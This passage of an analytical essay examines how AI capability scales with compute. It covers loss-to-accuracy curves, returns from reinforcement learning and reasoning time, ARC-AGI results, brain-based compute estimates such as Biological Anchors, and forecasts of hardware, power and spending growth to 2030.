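The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with whether an answer is right. A model can get better at predicting names and turns of phrase without getting better at arithmetic, where one wrong digit makes the result wrong.

Forecasters therefore often fit a second curve, from loss to test scores. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give a common form:

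$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{a}{1+e^{-b(L_0-L)}} + d.$$

Here $d$ is the score for guessing, $a + d$ is the highest score the model can reach, $L_0$ is the loss at which its score is halfway between them, and $b$ sets how steep the curve is. The tenfold increase in compute above lowers the loss by 0.035, but how much this raises the score depends on the model's starting loss. On a four-choice test with $d = 0.25$, $a = 0.75$ and an invented steepness of $b = 30$, a model at the midpoint improves from 62.5 to 80.6 per cent. A model whose loss is 0.15 higher improves only from 25.8 to 27.3 per cent, and one whose loss is 0.15 lower improves from 99.2 to 99.7 per cent.

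Actual test scores don't always follow even this curve. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite tests on which performance stops improving while the loss keeps falling, and others on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. In some of these cases, scores rose with size once the models were allowed to write out their reasoning, so the lack of progress had come partly from how the testers were using them.

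Small reductions in loss can also matter more than they appear to, because errors accumulate over long tasks. A model that makes a fatal mistake in 1 per cent of steps completes a 100-step task 37 per cent of the time. If its error rate falls by 30 per cent, it succeeds half the time, and two more such cuts raise its success rate to 71 per cent. If errors per step fell in proportion to the reducible loss, which nobody has established in general, the length of task a model can complete with 50 per cent success would grow by about 40 per cent with each tenfold increase in compute.

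### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a second way to turn compute into skill, but it extracts much less information from each token. If a model writes 10,000 tokens to solve a problem and learns only whether its answer was right, it gets at most one bit of information. In pretraining at a loss of 1.8 nats per token, the same number of tokens carries about 26,000 bits, although most of that is unpredictable detail. However, reinforcement learning lets the model discover solutions that aren't in its training data.

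In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord used charts published by OpenAI to estimate how much additional computation improves its reasoning models. The first chart shows o1's scores on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American school students. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33 to 66 per cent, while a hundredfold increase in thinking time raised it from about 20 to 80 per cent. In a later chart, which covers o1 and its successor o3, scores rose from about 26 to 88 per cent as reinforcement learning increased ten-thousandfold. Both charts imply a gain of about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, compared with 30 for thinking time in the first chart. Ord concluded that ten times as much reinforcement learning raises scores about as much as three times as much thinking time.

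Scaling up reinforcement learning was still worthwhile at first, because developers were using so little of it that large increases added little to total training compute. Raising it from 1 per cent of pretraining compute to 10 per cent adds only 9 per cent to the total. The next tenfold increase, to 100 per cent, adds 82 per cent, and the one after that multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought that leading developers were near the end of the stage when tenfold increases add little. He roughly estimated that they would need a million times as much reinforcement learning to match an advance like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 by that method alone.

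That estimate relies on several approximations, and Ord presented it as an educated guess. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, and most of the evidence came from one kind of mathematics contest. His cost argument is more reliable because it needs only arithmetic. Genewein and colleagues report that later training stages have since begun to use more compute than pretraining, so at least some developers now pay nearly the full price for each further increase.

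A score can't keep rising by 16 points for every tenfold increase, because it has a maximum. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how the gains level off, using more than 400,000 GPU hours of experiments. They described the success rate $R$ after compute $C$ as

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where $R_0$ is the starting rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute that achieves half of the possible gain, and $B$ is the steepness. (These $A$ and $B$ have nothing to do with the ones in the Chinchilla formula.) Suppose a model starts at 20 per cent, its ceiling is 60 and $B$ is 1. It reaches 40 per cent at $C_{\text{mid}}$, 56 per cent with ten times as much compute and 59.6 per cent with a hundred times. Beyond that, more of the same training is almost worthless.

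Khatri and colleagues found that many design choices, such as the order of the problems, mainly changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling. Others changed the ceiling itself. For example, calculating the model's final layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, which no amount of extra training would have done with the original setup. Larger models also had higher ceilings, so developers can raise the ceiling by using compute to train a bigger model. The formula predicted the results of a 100,000 GPU-hour run well, but the test problems were similar to the training problems, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether the skill carries over to other subjects.

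### Thinking time

A model can use extra thinking time to write a longer chain of reasoning or to make several separate attempts. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of success and a checker can recognise a correct answer, $k$ attempts succeed with probability $1 - (1-p)^k$. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time then succeeds 10 per cent of the time with ten attempts and 63 per cent with a hundred.

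Without a checker, extra attempts may be useless. The usual substitute is to take the most common answer. If the model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, more attempts make this method more likely to choose that wrong answer. Additional computation therefore helps most in fields like programming and formal mathematics, where software can easily check the result.

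Scores also typically level off as models think for longer, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that switching from high to maximum effort raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, from 88.3 to 90.4 per cent. On the easier ARC-AGI-1, the model scored 97.5 per cent at both settings.

Unlike training, reasoning also uses compute for every answer. The trillion-parameter model will have used as much compute for answers as for training after 3 billion answers with 10,000 tokens of reasoning each, or after 100 million answers with 30 times as much reasoning. Ord's analysis suggests that this multiple is realistic, because he found that most of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from their ability to use about 30 times as many tokens effectively. Inference used a large share of the hardware even before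 such models. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite Google's figure that inference accounted for 60 per cent of the company's machine-learning energy use between 2019 and 2021.

Ord distinguishes giving a model more time to think from making it more intelligent, but the first can lead to the second when developers train a model on the results of its own long deliberation. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero improved this way. It used search to find better moves than its network would have chosen alone, then trained the network to choose those moves directly. The network then needed less search to play as well. However, Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and the method is harder to apply where nobody can tell whether longer thinking led to a better answer.

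### The falling price of ARC-AGI-2

Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two to ten people without special training tried each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. ARC Prize publishes the cost per puzzle along with the score, so the results show how a model's score changes when more money is spent running it.

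In May 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0 per cent. By November, the winner of a public competition with strict limits on compute had reached 24 per cent at 20 cents a puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025 Results & Analysis* (Knoop, 2025) reports two results from the end of that year that cost more per puzzle. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6 per cent at $2.20, and Poetiq's system, which repeatedly refines answers from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 54 per cent at about $30.

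Across these three results, a tenfold increase in spending came with about 14 more points. The comparison is rough because the systems differ and the competition used its own set of puzzles. But if the pattern had continued, a score of 90 per cent would have cost over $10,000 a puzzle.

Opus 5 had reached 90.4 per cent by July 2026, at a cost ARC Prize calls slightly higher than that of earlier leaders. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* says that model scored over 90 per cent at "a negligible cost per task". Within about seven months, better models had reached scores that the old ones would have needed hundreds of times the spending to reach.

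This is strong evidence that developers didn't need hundreds of times the inference hardware to solve these puzzles, but weaker evidence that they needed little hardware overall, because the cost per puzzle leaves out most of what they spent on training. A developer may have used much more training compute to reduce the cost of each answer. Developers also had time to train their models on similar puzzles, since ARC Prize publishes some of them.

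The same models' scores rose later on ARC-AGI-3, the set of interactive games. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent, and three months later GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent, though it was already above 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. By September GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent with the same standard harness. Roughly this pattern would result if scores on each benchmark followed an S-shaped curve with a different midpoint. In mid-2026, progress would have appeared to be slowing on ARC-AGI-2, where scores were near the maximum, but accelerating on ARC-AGI-3.

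### Evidence that returns are weakening

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, in February 2025 and the more capable GPT-5 six months later. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training compute, because OpenAI had put more effort into the later training stages of a smaller model.

This counts against the view that the largest training run always produces the best model, but it doesn't show that pretraining had stopped working. Even if the Chinchilla formula held perfectly, ten times the compute would remove only 30 per cent of the reducible loss, so a developer could easily find a better use for the money. GPT-5 could also think before answering, which moved some computation from training to use. Epoch expected newer models to regain the lead in training compute once developers had scaled up the later stages of training.

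In March 2026 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of scaling, pointed to two companies that had spent heavily with disappointing results. In *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need*, he judged Meta's latest model good but not great, and quoted Elon Musk's admission that his company xAI was "not built right first time around". Marcus called the two efforts among the most expensive scientific experiments in history, and argued for explicit models of the world and for combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

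Both cases are good evidence that money and chips aren't sufficient, but neither shows how results change with compute. Marcus gives no compute figures and no results from the same methods with less compute, so the disappointment could have come from data, management or engineering. Musk's admission was about how the company was built, and most of its founders had left. A rival doing better with similar hardware would show that methods and people matter, but not how much either company would have gained or lost with a different number of chips.

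In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Hemant Shukla fitted an S-shaped curve to scores on the MMLU-Pro exam questions, using Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1 as its fixed points. He takes a score of 90 per cent as a stand-in for general AI and estimates that reaching it needs about $10^{25}$ FLOP. From there, he calculates, the gain from each tenfold increase in computation shrinks from about 12 points to 3, and then to less than 1. He concludes that scale alone is no longer the path to general AI.

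But this flattening is weak evidence about intelligence, because no score can exceed 100 per cent. If every tenfold increase removed 30 per cent of the remaining errors, a model at 90 per cent would climb to 93, then 95.1, then 96.6. The gains would shrink even though each increase removed the same share of the remaining errors. Shukla puts the ceiling near 95 per cent, although his rates of gain add up to about 99.

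The curve has other problems. Shukla applies Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34 to compute, but that exponent is for model size. As a result, a tenfold increase in compute removes 54 per cent of the reducible loss instead of 30. Anthropic doesn't publish its training compute, so one of the curve's two fixed points is a guess. A score of 90 per cent on exam questions is also a poor proxy for general AI as defined here, because the questions barely test the ability to handle long projects or unfamiliar situations.

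### Progress on a scale without a ceiling

One way around the ceiling on test scores is to combine many tests. Genewein and colleagues recommend benchmark stitching, which uses models' results on overlapping sets of tests to place all the models and tests on one scale. When models reach the top of the easier tests, harder ones measure further progress.

Epoch's Capabilities Index works this way, and its scores show no sign of a plateau. The leading score was about 142 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch puts the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. The rise in the year after GPT-5 was larger than would be expected if that model's modest training budget had marked the start of a general slowdown.

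However, the index can rise steadily over time even as returns to compute fall. If developers multiply their compute by the same factor every year, a straight line on the index means each additional point takes more FLOP than the last. This doesn't necessarily mean progress is slow, because an index point doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of finished work or number of solved problems. A small gain could matter a great deal if it makes a model reliable enough to work alone.

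OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the training compute of their leading 2026 models, so outsiders can't calculate how many index points a tenfold increase in compute now adds. The models also differ in data, training methods and thinking time. A developer could isolate the effect of compute by training the same design with several amounts of it and reporting the index score for each. Khatri and colleagues did something similar for reinforcement learning, but their largest run used less than 4 per cent of the GPU hours that DeepSeek used to train V3.

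## How much computation would be needed, and how fast hardware can supply it

Nobody can yet reliably predict how much capability the next tenfold increase in compute will add, so many forecasters instead estimate how much compute a system as capable as a person would need, then work out when hardware will supply it. For decades they based the compute estimate on the human brain.

### Counting the brain's operations

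The most careful estimate of this kind comes from a 2020 report by Joe Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy. His main method is to count the signals between neurons. The brain has roughly $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another, and each carries an average of 0.1 to 1 signals a second. That makes $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP a second to match the brain.

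Carlsmith compared this range with the results of other methods. One starts with the retina, whose processing engineers understand fairly well, and scales up to the whole brain. Another uses the minimum energy needed to erase information. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can't erase more than about $7 \times 10^{21}$ bits a second. He concluded that $10^{15}$ FLOP a second is probably enough to match the brain's performance, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that more than $10^{21}$ is needed.

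At peak speed, one of Google's TPU v7 chips already exceeds Carlsmith's central estimate. But he assumed that someone has the right software, which he thought might be very hard to create. With current methods, creating it means training a model, which takes far more compute than running one.

### Cotra's estimate of training compute

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, estimated the training compute later in 2020, in a report that most people call Biological Anchors. She was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which is a somewhat different target from general AI. Her main method multiplies three numbers:

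$$C = F \times n \times H.$$

$F$ is the compute the model uses for each second of experience, and $n$ is the number of samples it learns from. $H$ is the effective horizon length, the number of seconds of experience in each sample before the model gets feedback on its performance.

Cotra set $F$ near $10^{16}$ FLOP, ten times Carlsmith's central estimate, because engineers' designs may be less efficient than evolution's. She estimated $n$ by extrapolating from how existing models' need for data grew with their size. For a model with a few hundred trillion parameters, this gave roughly $10^{13}$ samples.

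The horizon was the most uncertain of the three. A model that predicts the next word finds out after every word whether it was right, so its horizon is about a second. A system that learned to run companies only from whether they succeeded might need years of experience for each sample. With the round numbers above for $F$ and $n$, the choice of horizon can change the answer by a factor of a billion:

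| Horizon per sample | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 1 second | $10^{29}$ |
| 1,000 seconds (17 minutes) | $10^{32}$ |
| $10^6$ seconds (12 days) | $10^{35}$ |
| $10^9$ seconds (32 years) | $10^{38}$ |

Cotra gave a 20 per cent probability to horizons between the first two rows, 30 per cent to those between the second and third, and 15 per cent to those between the last two. She gave most of the remainder to other anchors. The lowest is the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime. At $10^{15}$ FLOP a second for $10^9$ seconds, this comes to $10^{24}$ FLOP, which she adjusted upwards because artificial learners seemed less efficient than children. The highest, about $10^{41}$ FLOP, is the computation that all animals' nervous systems performed over roughly a billion years of evolution. After adding forecasts of hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency, she arrived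 at a median date of around 2050.

Cotra was right to adjust the lifetime anchor. Training xAI's Grok 4 took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, the most of any training run for which Epoch AI has published an estimate. That is 500 times the unadjusted anchor, and it didn't produce general AI.

The longest horizons also look less likely than they did in 2020. Developers still train models mostly on samples one token long, yet the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. Reinforcement learning on longer samples contributed to this, but nobody had to train a model from scratch on half-hour samples. It is unclear whether the same will be true of projects that take a year.

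### Whether brain estimates apply to AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected brain-based forecasts in a 2021 essay, calling them "the trick that never works". He argued that a brain and an AI system turn computation into intelligence by different methods, so the amount one uses gives almost no information about the amount the other needs. An AI system built with the methods of 1990 would have needed vastly more computation than a brain, while one built with methods nobody has found yet might need much less. Yudkowsky also pointed out that Moravec's 1988 brain-based forecast had put human-level machines at around 2010.

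Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors are most useful as bounds. If researchers could reach human-level AI by brute force with a certain amount of compute, they need at most that much, and any cleverer method would only bring the date forward. This reasonably defends Cotra's report, but it doesn't show that hardware growth is necessary. Showing that would require a lower bound.

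The writer Scott Alexander looked back at the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) released in March. He credits Cotra with anticipating the importance of scaling and the current AI boom, and thinks events have supported most of the assumptions her critics attacked. However, he no longer finds a date in the 2050s plausible, and says current opinion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

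Cotra's forecast went wrong mostly because algorithmic efficiency improved faster than she expected. She relied on the only study of its growth then available, which gave a rate that now looks much too low. Her assumptions about hardware held up fairly well. In 2022 she brought her median forward to 2040 by changing several other inputs, so someone who accepted the same method could have defended a wide range of dates.

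### A target based on writing

A compute target can be based on a task instead of on biology. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents a debate between two invented characters, a Believer and a Skeptic. The Skeptic claims that training an AI system reliable and smart enough to write a scientific paper would take $10^{35}$ FLOP, and treats that ability as the minimum for automating AI research. A footnote specifies that the model must produce a paper-length text that nobody could distinguish from a human's.

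The Chinchilla formula gives a figure of this size under plausible assumptions. Suppose a judge reads a text token by token and compares each token's probability if a person wrote it with its probability if the model did. If a person wrote the text, each token provides, on average, evidence equal to the model's reducible loss. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ units of evidence. At $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP the reducible loss is 0.118, so a perfect judge would need about 39 tokens.

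For the judge to need a whole paper of 10,000 tokens, the reducible loss would have to fall to 0.00046, which takes about $3 \times 10^{41}$ FLOP by the formula. But people aren't perfect judges. If a reader notices only a tenth of the available evidence, a reducible loss of 0.0046 is low enough, and the required compute falls to about $10^{35}$ FLOP. If the reader notices a hundredth, it falls to $3 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP. Each tenfold change in the reader's skill changes the required compute by a factor of about 3 million, because loss falls slowly with compute. These figures all extrapolate the formula far beyond the runs used to fit it.

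The standard is also questionable, because a system could write excellent papers that anyone would recognise as a machine's, or imitate a paper's style perfectly without discovering anything. Patel gave a 70 per cent chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would together lead to general AI by 2040, and a 30 per cent chance that the Skeptic was right. The Skeptic worried less about chips than about data, believing that such a run would need about 100,000 times as much text as the world has.

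### How fast training compute has grown

According to Genewein and colleagues, better manufacturing has multiplied compute per dollar by about 1.5 each year for six decades, and investment in AI hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year over the last decade. Together, these give growth of about 3.75 times a year, close to the fourfold yearly growth they report for the largest training runs.

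More recent figures are higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. Training costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, and the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. The product of these two rates is 5.2, which is consistent with the estimated growth in compute.

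On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of the recent growth in training compute and better chips for about a quarter. Irpan favored hardware because consumers around the world would pay for faster machines. Consumer demand may well have supported the long-run improvement in chips, but most of the recent growth in compute comes from AI companies spending more. Chips also improve unevenly. Epoch found that performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation.

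Part of the extra money pays for longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of leading models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. A developer who starts a long run commits to chips and methods that others will have improved on before it ends. On the current trend, runs will reach nine months around 2027. If training time then stopped growing and everything else kept growing at the same rate, training compute would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year instead of 5.

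The table converts each growth rate into the time it takes for a thousandfold increase.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Years for a 1,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 17 |
| Computing power of new AI chips sold | 2.5× | 7.5 |
| Computing power of the largest data center | 3.3× | 5.8 |
| Cost of training a leading model | 3.5× | 5.5 |
| Training compute, as in Genewein and colleagues | 4× | 5.0 |
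| Training compute, as in Epoch's latest figure | 5× | 4.3 |

The second row covers the whole industry, where growth has already slowed once. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity grew about sixfold a year in 2023, when ChatGPT had just set off a rush for chips, and have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

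### How long each target would take

The next table gives the years needed to get from Grok 4's $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to various targets, if the largest training runs keep growing at the same rate.

| Target (FLOP) | Where it comes from | At 5× a year | At 4× a year | At 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{29}$ | Cotra's method, 1-second horizon | 3.3 | 3.8 | 13 |
| $10^{32}$ | Cotra's method, 17-minute horizon | 7.6 | 8.8 | 30 |
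| $10^{35}$ | Patel's Skeptic; 12-day horizon | 12 | 14 | 47 |
| $10^{38}$ | Cotra's method, 32-year horizon | 16 | 19 | 64 |
| $10^{41}$ | Evolution | 20 | 24 | 81 |

The starting point is probably out of date, because Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and the leading developers don't publish their training compute. If the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year since then, they now use about $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. That would take 1.3 years off every entry in the fivefold column and about 5 years off every entry in the last column.

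The choice of target matters much more. A thousandfold difference in the target, well within the uncertainty of any of these estimates, adds 5 years if computation grows fourfold a year and 17 years if it grows 1.5-fold. General AI could arrive by about 2030 if $10^{29}$ FLOP is enough, but not until the late 2080s if it takes $10^{38}$ and spending stops growing.

The figure of 14 years for $10^{35}$ FLOP is also less realistic than it looks, because of what the run would cost. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, estimates that a Blackwell chip in a data center costs about $55,000, including everything around it. At the 40 per cent utilisation he assumes, the chip performs about $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP over four years. At that price, $10^{35}$ FLOP would cost about $44 quadrillion, excluding electricity. If chips improved by 1.5 times a year for 14 years, the price would fall 270-fold,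 but the run would still cost about $160 trillion, more than the world's current annual output.

So if general AI needed $10^{35}$ FLOP with today's methods, buying more hardware would not be a workable path to it before mid-century, and researchers would have to find methods that need less computation. By the same calculation, $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would cost about $90 billion, which the largest technology companies could plausibly afford.

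### What Epoch expected by 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI examined how large a training run would be technically feasible by the end of the decade. Its answer was about $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP, a run as far above GPT-4 as GPT-4 was above GPT-2. The analysts estimated separately how far each constraint would let training grow:

| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | $10^{28}$ to $3 \times 10^{29}$ |
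| Power across several US sites | $2 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Chip production | $10^{29}$ to $5 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Data | $6 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ |
| Delays within the training run | $3 \times 10^{30}$ to $10^{32}$ |

The last constraint would remain even with unlimited chips. A model has to finish one batch of data and update its parameters before it starts the next, and signals take time to pass through its layers and between chips. Beyond a certain batch size, adding more data to each batch improves training little. A larger model therefore needs more steps in sequence, and extra chips can't speed these up much. Epoch thought that faster connections or a different network layout could raise this limit. Even so, all the upper estimates in the table are at least 500 times below $10^{35}$.

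Epoch expected power to run short first, followed by chips. Its power calculation starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train on 16,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. With cooling and supporting equipment, each chip needs about 1,700 watts, or 27 megawatts for the whole cluster. A run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP is 5,000 times as large. But Epoch expected chips to become 4 times as efficient, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to double the operations per watt, and training runs to last 3 times as long. Together these would cut the power needed to about 200 times Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

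### Power and construction in 2026

So far, the power supply has grown at least as fast as that analysis required. In that analysis, campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts were likely by 2030, and Epoch now describes the largest AI data centers as approaching one gigawatt. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that rate, it would reach 5 gigawatts in late 2028.

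The chips also do more computation per watt. Epoch estimates that the largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has computing power equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. If the site uses about a gigawatt, it needs roughly 670 watts per H100 equivalent, compared with 1,700 in the 2024 calculation.

Colossus 2 could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about ten days, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 40 per cent utilisation. In nine months it could perform about $1.4 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, which is already within the range Epoch gave for a single campus in 2030, though near the bottom. Reaching $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP in the same time would take about 21 million H100 equivalents, or roughly half as many with 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch's lower estimates therefore look likely to be met, but its central estimate still requires several more years of rapid growth.

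Construction time gives some idea of whether that growth will happen. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so developers must already be working on most of the sites that will open by 2028. Among the largest sites Epoch lists, Google's Goodnight should reach 2.0 million H100 equivalents by October 2027, a site at Cedar Rapids 3.5 million by November 2027, and Meta's Hyperion 3.7 million by January 2028.

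These plans are ambitious but below the trend. The largest site's computing power has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and at that pace the record would pass 5 million by January 2028. The plans instead go from 1.5 million in November 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, doubling only about every 11 months. This could be an early sign that growth at single sites is slowing. It isn't conclusive, because Epoch's tracker covers an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute and may miss a large project, and companies sometimes expand their plans. But large construction projects also often finish late.

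A developer can also train one model across several sites. Epoch's 2024 analysis found that connections between data centers were unlikely to be a major obstacle compared with power. Splitting training across sites reduces the power needed at each one, so a slowdown at the largest site need not slow training by the same amount.

### Memory, packaging and chip production

Production of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging limited the supply of AI chips in 2024. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips, and advanced packaging joins these stacks to the processor closely enough for data to pass between them quickly. Epoch expected the factories for both to expand, and estimated that by 2030 a single developer could use about 100 million H100 equivalents for training, with a range from 20 million to 400 million.

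By January 2026, the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Used for a single training run for a year at 40 per cent utilisation, they would have performed about $1.9 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP, almost exactly what Epoch expected from one run in 2030.

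If the world total grew 2.5 times a year, it would reach almost 600 million H100 equivalents by January 2030. One developer would then need about a sixth of the total to have 100 million. Epoch assumed in 2024 that a company could obtain between 10 and 40 per cent of the available supply, so Epoch's central estimate still looks reachable if factories can sustain this growth rate for another four years.

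Hardware supply was still expanding quickly in 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter, 65 per cent more than in the second. Their total computing power grew faster, doubling to 2 million H100 equivalents, because the newer chips were more powerful. Memory and packaging can't have been a hard limit for Google in that quarter, although some of its gain may have come at the expense of other buyers.

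Memory also affects which models a developer can offer to the public. In a series of short posts, Nesov argues that a large model runs efficiently only if it fits in the memory of a group of closely connected chips. NVIDIA's older eight-chip servers have 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes of memory, its 72-chip Blackwell racks have 14 to 20, and the smallest group of TPU v7s, with 256 chips, has 50. He thinks OpenAI had to keep a smaller model as its main product until it had enough of the newer racks. One reader objected that DeepSeek serves its V3 model across 320 chips in separate servers, so good engineering can get around part of this limit.

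Processors could run short once memory and packaging catch up. A commenter on Nesov's essay estimates that AI uses only 5 to 10 per cent of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI processors. AI chip designers can expand by taking over capacity that phones and other products use now. Several commenters expect that option to run out around 2028, after which the designers will have to wait for new factories.

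### Whether growth will slow after 2027

Nesov argues that growth in computing power will slow mainly because of cost. The computing power of the leading training system grew about 3.55-fold a year from 2022 to 2026, while its cost rose about 2.35-fold a year to between $22 billion and $28 billion. At that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considers borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he doubts anyone will pay unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. Once spending stops rising, computing power grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. The 2,000-fold increase he expects between 2022 and 2028 would then take another 22 years to repeat.

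Toby Ord also expects slower progress, but for a different reason. In 2026 he predicted that progress would slow appreciably from 2027 because developers were running out of cheap ways to turn extra compute into capability. He thought they might still increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it cost as much as pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again after that. He also expected longer thinking time to become hard to afford. His argument could be right even if the chip supply kept growing at its current rate.

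Epoch AI's third reason to expect a slowdown is that OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the world as a whole by taking a growing share of the total. Epoch expects that they may hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their compute can grow only about as fast as total chip production. At the current rate for new chips, their compute would grow 2.5 times a year. A thousandfold increase would then take 7.5 years instead of 4.3, a much milder slowdown than the one Nesov describes.

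Spending can't keep growing at its historical rate for long either. Epoch puts AI capital expenditure at close to $1 trillion a year, a little under 1 per cent of world output. Three more years of 2.5-fold annual growth would bring that share to more than a tenth. In Patel's debate, the Believer says that developers could scale up GPT-4 by a factor of 10,000 before spending 1 per cent of world output. Such a run would take about $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP, and the $90 billion estimate above suggests that he was right about its cost. But the industry as a whole already spends almost 1 per cent of world output, because it also pays for many other runs and for serving customers.

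Readers have raised good objections to the severity of Nesov's forecast. Some point out that chip sellers could cut their large profit margins if demand weakened. Nesov accepts that this might reduce the cost of a whole system by as much as 60 per cent, but calculates that it would save under 3 of the 22 years. A commenter who models factories instead of budgets expects chip production to keep growing 1.3-fold a year and chips to improve 1.2-fold a year, or 1.56-fold combined. At that rate, the next 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years. Others worry that chips would improve more slowly than Nesov assumes, because chip companies would have less money for research once sales stopped growing.

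Events since Nesov's 2025 essay have also weakened the case for a slowdown as early as 2028. A $140 billion system would cost about a seventh of current annual AI capital expenditure, so it no longer seems borderline affordable. His figure for 2030 would take most of a year's expenditure, and a single company or a group of companies acting together would have to provide the money.

One reply to Ord's forecast is that developers haven't yet tested pretraining at the next large step in compute. Many of the data centers for it will open only between 2028 and 2030, so modest gains from recent models may reflect the small increases in pretraining compute that developers have been able to make. Bengio and colleagues write that between now and 2030, progress could plausibly slow because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to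 speed up AI research.

Slower growth in compute wouldn't slow AI progress immediately. Developers take time to learn to use larger clusters well, and they can keep finding better methods with the chips they have. One commenter on Nesov's essay guesses that if compute stopped growing quickly by 2029, progress wouldn't be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. If developers reach about $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP by then, how much further they can go will depend largely on how much customers will pay for the resulting systems.

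## How much progress came from hardware, algorithms and data

Hardware accounts for only part of the growth in effective compute. Genewein and colleagues use two yearly growth factors for hardware, 1.5 for compute per dollar and 2.5 for investment, and a factor of 3 for algorithmic efficiency. They multiply these to get 11.25, which they round down to 10.

### Splitting effective compute

Because the three rates multiply, their logarithms add up:

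$$\ln 1.5 + \ln 2.5 + \ln 3 = 0.41 + 0.92 + 1.10 = 2.42.$$

On this scale, hardware accounts for 55 per cent of the growth (17 per cent from better chips and 38 per cent from higher spending) and algorithms for 45 per cent.

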